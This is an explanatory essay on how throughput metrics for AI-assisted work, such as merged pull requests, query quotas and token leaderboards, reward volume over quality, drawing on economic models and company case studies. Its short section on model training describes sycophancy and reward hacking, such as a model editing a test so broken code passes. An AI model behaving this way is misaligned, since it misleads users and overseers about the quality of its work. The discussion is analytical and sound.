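# Volume and quality when AI-assisted work is judged by throughput

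## What does it mean to judge AI-assisted work by throughput?

A throughput metric is a count of work used or produced per unit of time, such as merged code changes per engineer per month or papers per researcher per year. Organisations that have bought AI tools often use such counts to judge whether the tools are worth the cost. In June 2025, for example, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request (PR) is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it merges into the project.

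*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed that company, which it keeps anonymous, and cautions that throughput is "only a proxy for productivity". The company counted merges as a measurable stand-in for engineers' productivity, which is hard to measure directly. The worry is that AI can produce plausible work quickly while checking its quality still takes time, so the number of merges can rise even if the value of the work does not.

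### Four kinds of measure

Measures of work run along a line, from the tools people consume to the good that comes of what they make.

| Kind of measure | Software | Research | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage: tools consumed | AI tokens per developer | AI tokens per laboratory | Share of staff who open the AI assistant each week |
| Activity: actions taken | Code commits made | Experiments run | Emails sent, meetings attended |
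| Output: items delivered | PRs merged | Papers submitted | Reports finished, tasks closed |
| Outcome: the good those items do | Less downtime, problems solved for users | Findings that others confirm and build on | Fewer errors, more satisfied customers |

A token is a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes, and providers usually bill by the token. Throughput metrics belong to the usage, activity and output rows. People want those things for the sake of outcomes, and the further a measure is from the outcome, the more easily it can rise without the outcome improving. An engineer can use tokens without writing any code, or merge code that no customer ever uses.

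Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software research programme DORA, treats the token count as a pure input and therefore very easy to game. He cites Salesforce's move to counting "Agentic Work Units" (completed pieces of work) as one way to see the impact delivered. That seems generous, because a completed unit is still an output and may not have helped anybody.

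Usage counts are a legitimate way to check whether employees have adopted a tool. In a June 2026 article for SHRM, the American human-resources association, Roy Maurer quotes the analyst Jake Paul, who separates "Are they using it?", a question about adoption, from tokens per quarter, which works as a performance score. A company that has just paid for a tool has good reason to ask the adoption question, but problems start when a manager treats the answer as a measure of performance.

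### Why organisations count

Counts take almost no effort to collect. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) describes a daily report for each code repository that gives the number of qualifying pull requests merged, the median wait for a first review and the median time from final review to merge. GitHub hosts the code and compiles these figures automatically, so a manager can get them without reading any of the code.

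Counts also allow comparison. To test whether its AI tool, Rovo Dev, made a difference, the software firm Atlassian matched repositories that had adopted it with similar ones that had not. The headline result in Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* is 19% more merged PRs per month for the adopters. This comparison needs a number that exists for every repository before and after adoption. Merged PRs provide one, but there is no such number for "good code".

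The units being counted may not be comparable. Shore (2026) argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that nothing a software team makes comes in standard sizes, since some features are bigger than others and some bugs take far longer to fix. He defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, so by his definition a team can speed up without becoming more productive.

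Throughput can also be measured sooner than quality. A merge is counted immediately, but a flaw in the merged code may surface months later, when another engineer builds on it, and a weak research finding may stand until somebody tries to repeat it. People can disagree about quality more than about a count. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) divides the judgement of a research paper into novelty, significance and validity (whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims). In Ma's view, novelty and significance are partly social judgements, and two competent reviewers can disagree about them in good faith.

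Intercom, which makes customer-support software, offers the best defence of counting output. It divides its merged PRs by the number of people in research and development, from engineers to the vice-president of product design. Fin's *2×*, a post on the website of Intercom's AI product, concedes that the measure is easy to criticise and explains why the company uses it. Intercom's leaders think of the organisation as a factory that produces merged PRs, and they believe that expecting a higher count puts pressure on the whole production line and exposes its bottlenecks. They divide by all staff because all staff are a cost and all can affect the result. They advise other firms to accept an imperfect measure and get started. They also track other numbers, including weekly spending on AI (usage) and downtime from faulty code changes (outcome).

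This is partly right, since a manager who rejects every imperfect measure has only impressions to go on, and impressions are proxies too. But Intercom chose its count deliberately and also watched outcomes. Wesley Paterson, a consultant whom Maurer also interviewed, describes leaders who end up relying on counts because they do not know which outcomes matter and so measure whatever they can easily see.

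### What AI changes

Judging work by counting output had a poor record well before language models. According to Jake Paul, IBM judged engineers by lines of code for decades and got bloated software as a result. AI makes the output that managers count easier to produce.

Ma describes the mechanism in science, and it also applies to other work. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time. This kept many unreliable papers from being written and made authorship a costly signal, one that readers can trust because it is hard to fake. AI has reduced the effort needed to produce a plausible paper much more than the effort needed for verification, which means checking whether a piece of work is correct and useful. Reviewers can therefore do their jobs exactly as before and still let more bad work through, because they had relied on the difficulty of writing a plausible paper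 to keep many unreliable ones from reaching them.

The work also falls on different people. An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to know whether it is sound has to check it separately. According to Ma, the effort of verifying one item, multiplied by the number of items, has to stay within the capacity of the people verifying them. Suppose a department head reads 40 reports a month at half an hour each, which takes 20 hours. If AI lets the staff write 100 reports and each still needs half an hour, the reading takes 50 hours, and the department head will start to skim.

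The gap between drafting and checking varies by field. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so checking takes people very little effort. Ma acknowledges that science outside mathematics has no such formal standard. Code with thorough automatic tests falls in the middle, and a strategy memo is near the opposite extreme from a Lean proof.

The substance of a piece of work is what it establishes or does, and its polish is how well its author has presented it. Polish used to take enough effort that it hinted at substance. A long report with clean tables suggested that somebody had spent weeks with the material, and tidy, well-commented code suggested a careful programmer. A language model produces fluent prose and tidy code whether or not the work has substance, so readers can no longer take them as a sign of effort.

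The economists Fahn and Li describe how overloaded decision-makers are tempted to rubber-stamp polished output. They give the example of Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee to the government after its 237-page report was found to contain apparent AI-generated errors, including citations to papers that do not exist. In a tally of deliverables, the report would still have counted as finished work.

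Workslop is the current name for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance the task. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) popularized the word in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, which draws on a survey of workers. In *AI Workslop*, the philosopher de Fine Licht (2026) connects it to an older problem in workplace ethics, the withholding of effort, and asks when producing workslop is wrong and when it might be permissible or even required. The question matters for anyone inclined to blame the worker, because a document with little substance may be a reasonable response to an employer who counts documents that nobody reads.

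### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts its history in *Goodhart’s law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country picked the definition that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

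Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975 that any steady pattern seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for distinguishing between students the more everyone expects to get one.

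Goodhart calls his remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. It describes a tendency, so we should not expect every target to fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that can improve a system up to a point, after which pushing on it further does nothing or does harm. Goodhart also noticed a problem relevant to companies with AI targets. The people under a target have a reason to change their behaviour, but the authorities who set it want to announce a success and may be lenient about manipulation when they see it.

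In the same year as the Sydney conference, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, an essay on organisations that reward a different behaviour from the one they want. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing. This problem differs a little from Goodhart's, because the central banks' measures were good until somebody used them as targets, whereas Kerr's organisations rewarded the wrong thing from the beginning. A firm that counts merged PRs could run into either problem.

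Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do it. On this view, a software firm might pay for speed and rely on its engineers' professional pride to maintain quality. Only evidence could settle whether pride is enough when drafting takes almost no effort.

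### The same problem in model training

Developers of AI models face a version of the manager's difficulty. They cannot measure the quality of millions of answers directly, so they train on a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to produce answers that get high ratings from people or from a reward model. The reward model is trained on human comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer.

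Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can develop if raters preferred agreement. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, as when a model that should repair a program edits the test so that the broken program passes. These failures only loosely parallel those of office metrics, because a rating is a score and a merged pull request is a unit in a count. But in both cases, work is rewarded for looking right to a checker who cannot see everything.

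### Three claims to keep apart

Complaints about AI and volume tend to run three claims together:

- AI raises the volume of work.
- The average quality of the work falls.
- The metric is what causes the fall.

Volume and quality need separate evidence. A before-and-after count with a decent comparison group is enough to show a change in volume. A fall in quality shows up only in a measure independent of the count, such as defects, failed replications or the judgement of experts who do not know how the work was made.

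A fall in quality is not enough to blame the metric. Quality could also fall because people are still learning the tools or because reviewers are swamped, and either could happen in a firm that doesn't measure throughput. A better test would compare people who have the same AI tools but different incentives. Goodhart could make a rough version of this comparison, between money-supply measures that banks had targeted and those they had not. Such comparisons are scarce for AI. At the company with the doubling target, everyone received the target on the same day, so He and colleagues could not separate its direct effect from that of any other company-wide change at the time. They estimated the effect of adopting AI instead.

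A real fall in average quality is not always a loss. A team that used to deliver 10 items a month, 9 of them sound, might now deliver 20, 16 of them sound. The share of sound items has dropped from 90% to 80%, but the team produces 7 more of them. It also produces 4 bad items instead of 1. If each bad item destroys as much value as *k* sound items create, the old month was worth 9 − *k* and the new one is worth 16 − 4*k*. The new month is better if *k* is below 7/3, or about 2.3. *k* is close to zero for a typo in an internal memo, but it could be in the hundreds for a fault in a payment system, where the extra volume would do far more harm than good. This calculation also leaves out the time spent checking ten more items.

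Appfire's *The AI metrics your board wants (but nobody knows how to measure)* describes the software vendor's own experience. The share of its code that survives without a rewrite fell by 14%, but its engineers spent 26% less time on rework because they fixed mistakes faster than before. Appfire judged this a good tradeoff. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and its judgment holds only if rework time captures most of the harm caused by the mistakes, including any that customers found first.

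## Why would rewarding volume favour work that only looks good?

### Forty-eight reports or twelve

Suppose a worker has 480 minutes in a day and an AI tool that drafts short reports. Getting a draft and sending it on takes 10 minutes. Checking it properly and fixing the errors brings the total to 40 minutes. The worker can deliver 48 unchecked reports a day or 12 checked ones. Suppose also that unchecked reports are right 80% of the time and checked reports 98% of the time.

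A manager who counts reports will prefer the 48 unchecked ones, whatever happens to them afterwards. Suppose each right report adds 1 unit of value to the organisation and each wrong one subtracts *L*. The unchecked day yields on average 38.4 right reports and 9.6 wrong ones, worth 38.4 − 9.6*L*. The checked day yields on average 11.76 right and 0.24 wrong, worth 11.76 − 0.24*L*. The two days are worth the same when *L* is about 2.8. If *L* is higher than that, the worker should check, and if it is above 4, the 48 unchecked reports do more harm than good.

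Counting only the correct reports would not help. The unchecked day still scores higher, 38.4 to 11.76, because the manager has left out the damage done by the 9.6 wrong reports.

*L* depends on the job, just as the harm from a bad item did in the earlier example of a team delivering 20 items a month. If an automatic test rejects a faulty report as soon as it arrives, *L* is close to zero, and the fast day is worth more than three times as much as the careful one.

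The break-even value of *L* also depends on how good the AI is. It rises from 2.8 to about 15.7 if unchecked reports are right 95% of the time and checked reports stay at 98%. If checking still removes nine errors in ten, checked reports are right 99.5% of the time and the break-even is still about 14.4. Better models therefore widen the range of jobs in which volume is the right choice, and a manager who asked for more checking in all of those jobs would be wasting people's time. But the count is 48 against 12 in every case, so it cannot help a manager tell which jobs need checking.

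### Where the effort goes

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic explanation of why a worker who knows that the reports need checking would still put volume first. It covers cases where an employee has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a factory pays by the piece, and workers may raise volume at the expense of quality if volume is easy to measure and quality is not.

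In their simplest version, a contractor remodelling a house can spend time on finishing by the deadline, which is easy to measure, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. The same reasoning applies to drafting and checking. Suppose a worker earns a fixed wage plus a small bonus for each report.

1. Another minute of drafting adds to the bonus.
2. Another minute of checking adds nothing to it.
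3. Both minutes are equally tiring.

The worker therefore moves every minute from checking to drafting, however small the bonus is. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the work is worthless to the customer if the unmeasured part gets no attention. It follows that the employer should pay a flat wage, even if the worker does not mind a risky income.

A flat wage gets work done in this model because people will work up to a point without extra pay. Up to that point they don't mind how they divide their time, so they divide it the way the employer wants.

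Checking drops all the way to zero only because the model treats a minute of one task as a perfect substitute for a minute of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure drafting without error and cannot measure checking at all, the best bonus per unit of drafting is

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more drafting, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more checking. The *C* terms describe how the worker's burden grows with each kind of effort, and their ratio is the amount of checking the worker gives up for each extra unit of drafting. Because nobody pays for checking, the worker does it only until more would become a burden, and extra drafting makes the worker reach that point sooner. For each extra unit of drafting, the employer gains *B*₁ but loses *B*₂ times the checking given up,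 and should pay only for the difference.

Suppose an extra unit of drafting is worth 1, an extra unit of checking is worth 2, and each unit of drafting displaces half a unit of checking. The best bonus for drafting is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, even though the drafts are valuable. If drafting displaces less checking than that, some bonus is justified. If the two tasks help each other, as they might for a programmer who writes tests while coding, the bonus should be larger than the value of the drafting alone.

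When workers get a bonus for each report, generative AI increases the reward for skipping checks because it makes drafts faster to write. Suppose a report used to take 90 minutes to write and 30 to check. Skipping the check saved enough time to write a third of another report. If AI cuts the writing time to 10 minutes, skipping the same check saves enough time to write three more, so the worker can earn nine times as much extra bonus by skipping it.

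I would not take the extreme version literally, and neither do most firms that pay by the piece.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that manufacturers who use them often also monitor quality closely. The strict result also depends on workers having no preference between careful and careless work when the pay is equal. An engineer who would be ashamed to merge broken code prefers careful work, and a small bonus for volume may not overcome that preference.

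### Better AI, worse work

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same choice when AI is available. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and a worker who delegates also decides how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker puts in all the effort, but the employer has more at stake in whether the task succeeds.

Workers in this model settle into one of three habits: working by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating and checking. They switch abruptly because if delegating one task is slightly better for the worker than doing it by hand, delegating all such tasks is better still. A tiny change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore change how all the work gets done.

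This is how a better AI can lower quality. In the model's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors gains nothing from checking its work. If doing the task by hand takes this worker 1 unit of effort, delegating would save that unit but lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand.

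Now suppose the developer raises the AI's success rate to 70%. The worker loses only 0.7 by delegating and still saves 1, so the worker delegates. The success rate of the finished work drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2, even though the AI has improved.

With these numbers, the harm occurs only when the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%. Below that range the worker doesn't delegate, and above it the AI is close enough to the worker's standard that the employer gains from the saved effort. Huang and colleagues chose their parameters to make such effects visible, so the range is not an estimate. In this model, workers who are good at spotting errors also do better with AI. Workers with intermediate checking skills are just good enough at checking to be tempted to delegate, but not good enough to protect the employer.

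The employer in this model judges results rather than counting output, so quality can fall even without a throughput metric. Counting output would make the problem worse, because a worker who gets the same credit for a right report as for a wrong one has no financial stake in accuracy and will delegate whenever it saves any effort.

Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. With the AI's help, one clinician spent about a third less time per case but matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% when working alone. This fits the pattern the model describes, but the difference is only two cases out of 38, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a test of the model.

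Working in a team gives people another reason to cut effort, since each member bears the full burden of their own work but gets only a share of the proceeds. *Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two workers who each receive 30% of a project's value. Without AI, one works at full effort and the other at a quarter of full effort, and the project is worth 4. When AI can make a modest contribution on the second worker's behalf, that worker stops making any effort and the value drops to about 3.6. Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that in some teams an AI that adds almost nothing can take a worker from full effort to none, but they don't show that such teams are common.

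### Picking the winner on looks

Even if nobody changes how hard they work, volume can favour polish because of how people choose among drafts. Suppose a reviewer picks the best of 100 drafts. Each draft has substance *S* and polish *P*, which vary independently and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The reviewer cannot see substance separately and goes by an overall impression, *S* + *aP*, where *a* is the weight of polish.

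The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The impression has a standard deviation of √(1 + *a*²), and substance accounts for only 1/(1 + *a*²) of its variance. Multiplying these together gives the winner's expected substance:

2.51 / √(1 + *a*²)

A reviewer who ignores polish picks a winner with a substance of 2.51. The winner's substance falls to about 1.77 if polish counts as much as substance (*a* = 1), and to about 0.79 if it counts three times as much (*a* = 3). Adding drafts helps little. With 1,000 drafts and *a* = 3, the winner's substance is only about 1.03, slightly less than a reviewer with *a* = 1 would get from 10 drafts.

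It is a strong assumption that polish and substance are independent. When polish was still a sign of substance, a reviewer swayed by polish also selected for some substance. The table shows the winner's expected substance for different correlations between them.

| Correlation of substance and polish | Polish counts equally (*a* = 1) | Polish counts triple (*a* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.74 |
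| 0 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.47 |

If AI makes every draft polished regardless of its substance, it could move a reviewer from the top row towards the middle one. A reviewer who gives polish triple weight would then pick a winner with less than half as much substance, despite being just as careful as before. In the bottom row, authors take time away from the substance of their work to polish it, and the same reviewer does worse than someone who picks a draft at random.

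These weights are invented, and few reviewers choose among 100 versions of the same thing. AI may also improve the drafts. If it raised every draft's substance by one standard deviation, the winner in the middle row at *a* = 3 would have substance of 1.79, which offsets the whole loss from the weaker correlation. The same calculation applies when developers use a reward model to choose among an AI's answers.

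### When authors learn what reviewers like

Authors learn what gets accepted and put their effort into that. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model this for academic journals, though they intend the argument to also cover app stores and other bodies that certify quality. They compare a journal, whose reviewers endorse papers as significant, with an online platform that runs the same automatic checks but endorses nothing, and ask when the journal's reviewers lead authors to do more substantive work.

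In the simplest version, the reviewers help if

(weight on polish) / (weight on substance) < *κ* / *ρ*

where *κ* (kappa) is the cost of polish and *ρ* (rho) is how strongly polish and substance compete for the author's time. The condition comes from the amount of substantive effort that is best for the author:

substance = *θ*(*κA* − *ρB*) / (*χκ* − *ρ*²)

*A* and *B* are the career rewards for substance and polish, *θ* (theta) is the author's ability and *χ* (chi) is the cost of substance. Substantive effort increases when reviewers reward substance, which raises *A*, and decreases when they reward polish, which raises *B*. It rises overall only if the inequality above holds.

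The full version also allows for polish that is wasted because it does nothing to communicate the research. If *λ* (lambda) is the loss to society from that waste, the threshold becomes (*κ* + *λρ*) / (*ρ* + *λχ*).

AI lowers *κ*, which lowers the threshold in both versions. When good writing took weeks, a reviewer with a weakness for it did little harm, because exploiting that weakness took authors too much time. Once polish takes almost no effort, authors can exploit it, so a reviewer whose tastes haven't changed may now be pulling them away from substance.

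Bichler and Gopal find that reviewers may keep trusting polish even after everybody has it. Able authors produce more substance and more polish, so among genuine papers polish remains a clue to substance. A reviewer who makes the best linear prediction from the available clues will still give polish some weight, and that weight can grow as polish gets easier to produce.

In one of their examples, *κ* falls from 0.005 to 0.004. The threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, while the reviewers' weight on polish, relative to substance, rises from about 0.28 to 0.46. Before the change, an author with a given ability puts 0.862 units of effort into substance with the journal and 0.816 with the platform. Afterwards the figures are 0.754 and 0.769, so the journal has become slightly harmful. Bichler and Gopal say this reversal requires polish to be far easier to produce than substance. In another set of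 examples they plot, reviewers never cross the threshold. Reviewers may also turn against polish if hollow papers are common enough and more polished than the genuine ones.

The most important objection is that AI also makes substantive work easier, by helping with coding, calculations and data. In the effort formula, an author with *θ* = 1, *A* = 2, *B* = 1, *ρ* = 0.1 and a cost of 1 for both polish and substance puts in substantive effort of about 1.92. If the cost of polish falls by three quarters, substantive effort drops to 1.67. But if the cost of substance also falls by just a fifth, substantive effort rises to 2.11, above its starting level. Bichler and Gopal accept that easier execution raises substantive effort, but only up to a limit, because they assume that AI does not make it easier to have and interpret an original idea. That assumption looks less safe now that AI systems are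 solving famous open problems in mathematics.

The crowding-out also requires that polishing take time away from substance. If an author can polish a paper by pressing a button, *ρ* is zero and making polishing easier does not change the effort spent on substance.

Bichler and Gopal also looked at 150,634 reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers score presentation and contribution separately. In 2024 and 2025, when two reviewers of the same paper differed by one point on presentation and agreed on the rest, the higher scorer's overall rating was about 0.2 standard deviations higher, an association roughly 40% as strong as the one for contribution. This does not prove that polish sways reviewers, because a reviewer who likes a paper may score everything generously, and clear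 writing makes evidence easier to judge. Nobody has measured the costs that would place the conference above or below the threshold.

### When careful producers leave

Careful people may also stop competing. The classic argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which is about used cars (a lemon is a bad car). Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

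In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on sale is 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. A lower price drives away the better of the remaining cars, and average quality falls again. At any price *p*, the average car on sale is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so no trade takes place. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

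The market works again if both sides know the quality or are equally ignorant of it. A consultant who sends a client an AI report without reading it knows little more than the client about its errors. But the consultant does know whether anybody checked the report, so the argument applies more to hidden differences in care than to hidden errors.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies Akerlof's argument to AI output. Cao divides work into the kind that rests on years of human learning and the kind that doesn't, and assumes that the former is worth more. A buyer will inspect the work only if

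*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

where *g* is how reliably inspection distinguishes the two kinds, Δ*q* is the difference in their value and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. Suppose careful work is worth 10, quick work is worth 4 and inspection costs 2. If *g* is 0.5, inspection brings an expected gain of 3 and is worthwhile. If AI output comes to resemble careful work and *g* falls to 0.2, the gain is only 1.2 and the buyer stops inspecting.

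The buyer then pays everyone the average value, which is 8.2 if 70% of the work is careful. Careful producers whose costs are 8.5 would lose money at that price, so they leave. If the careful share drops to 50% as a result, the average falls to 7, and careful producers whose costs are 7.5 leave too.

Cao sorts fields by how far this has gone. In clinical medicine, mistakes are so serious that doctors still review AI-written notes. In law, checking persists because courts punish lawyers who file invented citations. Academic publishing has gone further because reviewers receive more papers than they can check thoroughly. Online platforms have gone furthest because they pay for attention. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos, but says the label does not limit a video's audience or eligibility to earn money.

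The weak point is the assumption that work is worth more when it took years of learning to produce. If an AI-assisted report is just as good, Δ*q* is zero and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring where it came from. Producers who spent years learning would then be leaving because of ordinary competition, as when machine-made cloth replaced handmade cloth. Cao answers that fields need experienced people to do the checking, and will have fewer of them if beginners can no longer earn a living while they learn. That long-term worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that today's output is worse.

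Bichler and Gopal describe how a journal could suddenly lose its careful authors. Able authors will wait for a review only if the journal's endorsement is valuable, and it is valuable only if most of the papers the journal endorses are genuine contributions. A flood of low-value papers lengthens the wait, and any that reviewers endorse by mistake make the endorsement less credible.

In the numerical example, the potential supply of genuine papers is 1, reviewers can handle 1.5 papers in the same period, and they endorse junk as readily as genuine work. Authors submit 0.97 genuine papers when the junk inflow is 0.1, and 0.73 when it is 0.4. They still submit 0.29 when the junk inflow is about 0.68, but with slightly more junk, genuine submissions drop abruptly to zero. Reducing the junk again would not necessarily bring authors back, because each has reason to stay away while the others do.

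This tipping point is not inevitable. Bichler and Gopal give a case in which AI increases the junk inflow but never pushes it above 0.2, and the journal survives. Junk causes delays but doesn't damage the journal's credibility if reviewers never endorse it. The example also holds the reviewers' capacity fixed, so it is weak evidence about a journal that can recruit more of them or use AI to remove junk before review.

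The journal's published papers could give a misleading impression of its health long before any collapse. Longer waits drive away the less able genuine authors first, because they gain less from an endorsement. If the journal's credibility holds steady, the average quality of its genuine papers then rises, even though authors as a whole produce a smaller amount of substantive work.

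## How do people behave when their AI use or output is counted?

A count of AI use or output can rise for three reasons. People may game it by adding items just to raise the number. They may produce more of what the manager wanted. Or they may check each item less and use the time saved to produce more, like the worker in the earlier example who could send 48 unchecked reports a day. The total looks the same in each case, so the only way to tell them apart is to examine the items.

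### Two hundred queries a month

For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the full text and time of every query that staff at a large Chinese medical-device company typed into the company's internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees, including salespeople, engineers and administrators, on March 1, 2025. A salesperson using it could prepare a client profile and sales pitch for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. But only 14.8% of staff had tried it by the end of the month.

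On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they fell short and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly. The share of staff who had used the assistant at least once reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have started using the assistant anyway.

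Those who used the assistant aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. Among monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. People who used the tool only when it helped them would have no reason to stop at 200. Many also waited until late in the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7–8%.

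Gong and colleagues called a query low quality if it was personal, off-task, or an exact repeat of one the same employee had typed that month. They used a language model to judge relevance, and its judgements agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 1,000 queries. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were low quality.

That figure could be too high or too low. An employee who reworded the same pointless question, or asked about something they already knew, would pass as a useful user. But people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer, and some would ask off-task questions even without a quota. A better test of how much the target mattered is what happened when the company relaxed it.

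### What the lower target removed

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target from 200 queries to 100 after branches reported that 200 took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at the queries. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding, and others treated it as a guideline that needed further confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 enforced the old target throughout. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees who had the same tool in the same month but faced different targets.

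The share of low-quality queries fell from 31% under the old target to 18% under the new one. In the comparison between branches, lowering the target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of those 29, or about 90%. A manager who judged the extra queries by the average quality of all queries would therefore have greatly overrated them.

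Useful queries fell by only 2.7 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 useful queries to a gain of about 6. Employees in the branches that switched had been submitting about 63 a month. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend, the fall became larger and marginally significant. But queries with the highest score for work relevance rose by 11.5 per employee per month, so the lower target does not seem to have reduced the best uses of the tool.

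Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the more than 500 salespeople whose results Gong and colleagues could observe. The time saved seems too small to explain this, since even at five minutes each, 29 fewer queries would free less than two and a half hours a month. The quota may have hurt sales beyond the time it took up if the month-end rush interrupted people who were trying to close deals. The salespeople came from only eight branches, and the margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

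Employees still aimed for the new target of 100, and 11% of nonzero monthly totals matched it exactly. But 25% were above 110, whereas only 5% had been above 220 under the old target, so more people were using the assistant beyond what the rule required. Employees who had tried it voluntarily before the mandate also made fewer repeated and off-task queries when the target fell, so the higher target had led even willing users to pad their totals.

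### Token leaderboards

A less controlled version of this happened at several American technology companies in 2026. Employees engaged in "tokenmaxxing", which means using more AI tokens than the work needs in order to look productive or enthusiastic about AI. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked staff by the tokens they used, and called it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model Claude. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, the board covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. That would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, although Meta probably paid much less.

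Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work, and that many colleagues were running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that used huge numbers of tokens to little effect. One engineer linked some outages to careless AI-written code by people who seemed to care more about volume than about the product. This is one person's impression, and it is the only sign in these accounts that the counting harmed the product as well as the budget.

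Microsoft and Salesforce had similar dashboards. A Microsoft engineer admitted to asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, prototyping features only to throw them away, and using an agent for jobs that were faster by hand. The engineer was new to the company and didn't want to appear to use too little AI. At Salesforce, a widget showed the minimum the company expected each engineer to spend, recently $170 across two coding tools. Staff could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

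When a rule sets a minimum, as the 200-query rule did, people can stop once they reach it. A ranking has no such stopping point, because moving up always takes more tokens. This may be why the leaderboards became so expensive.

Amazon's KiroRank ranked employees by their token use on Kiro, the company's AI tool for software development. Employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon had told staff that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) reports that several of them worried managers were watching anyway. A count can therefore act as an incentive even when the employer says it isn't meant to.

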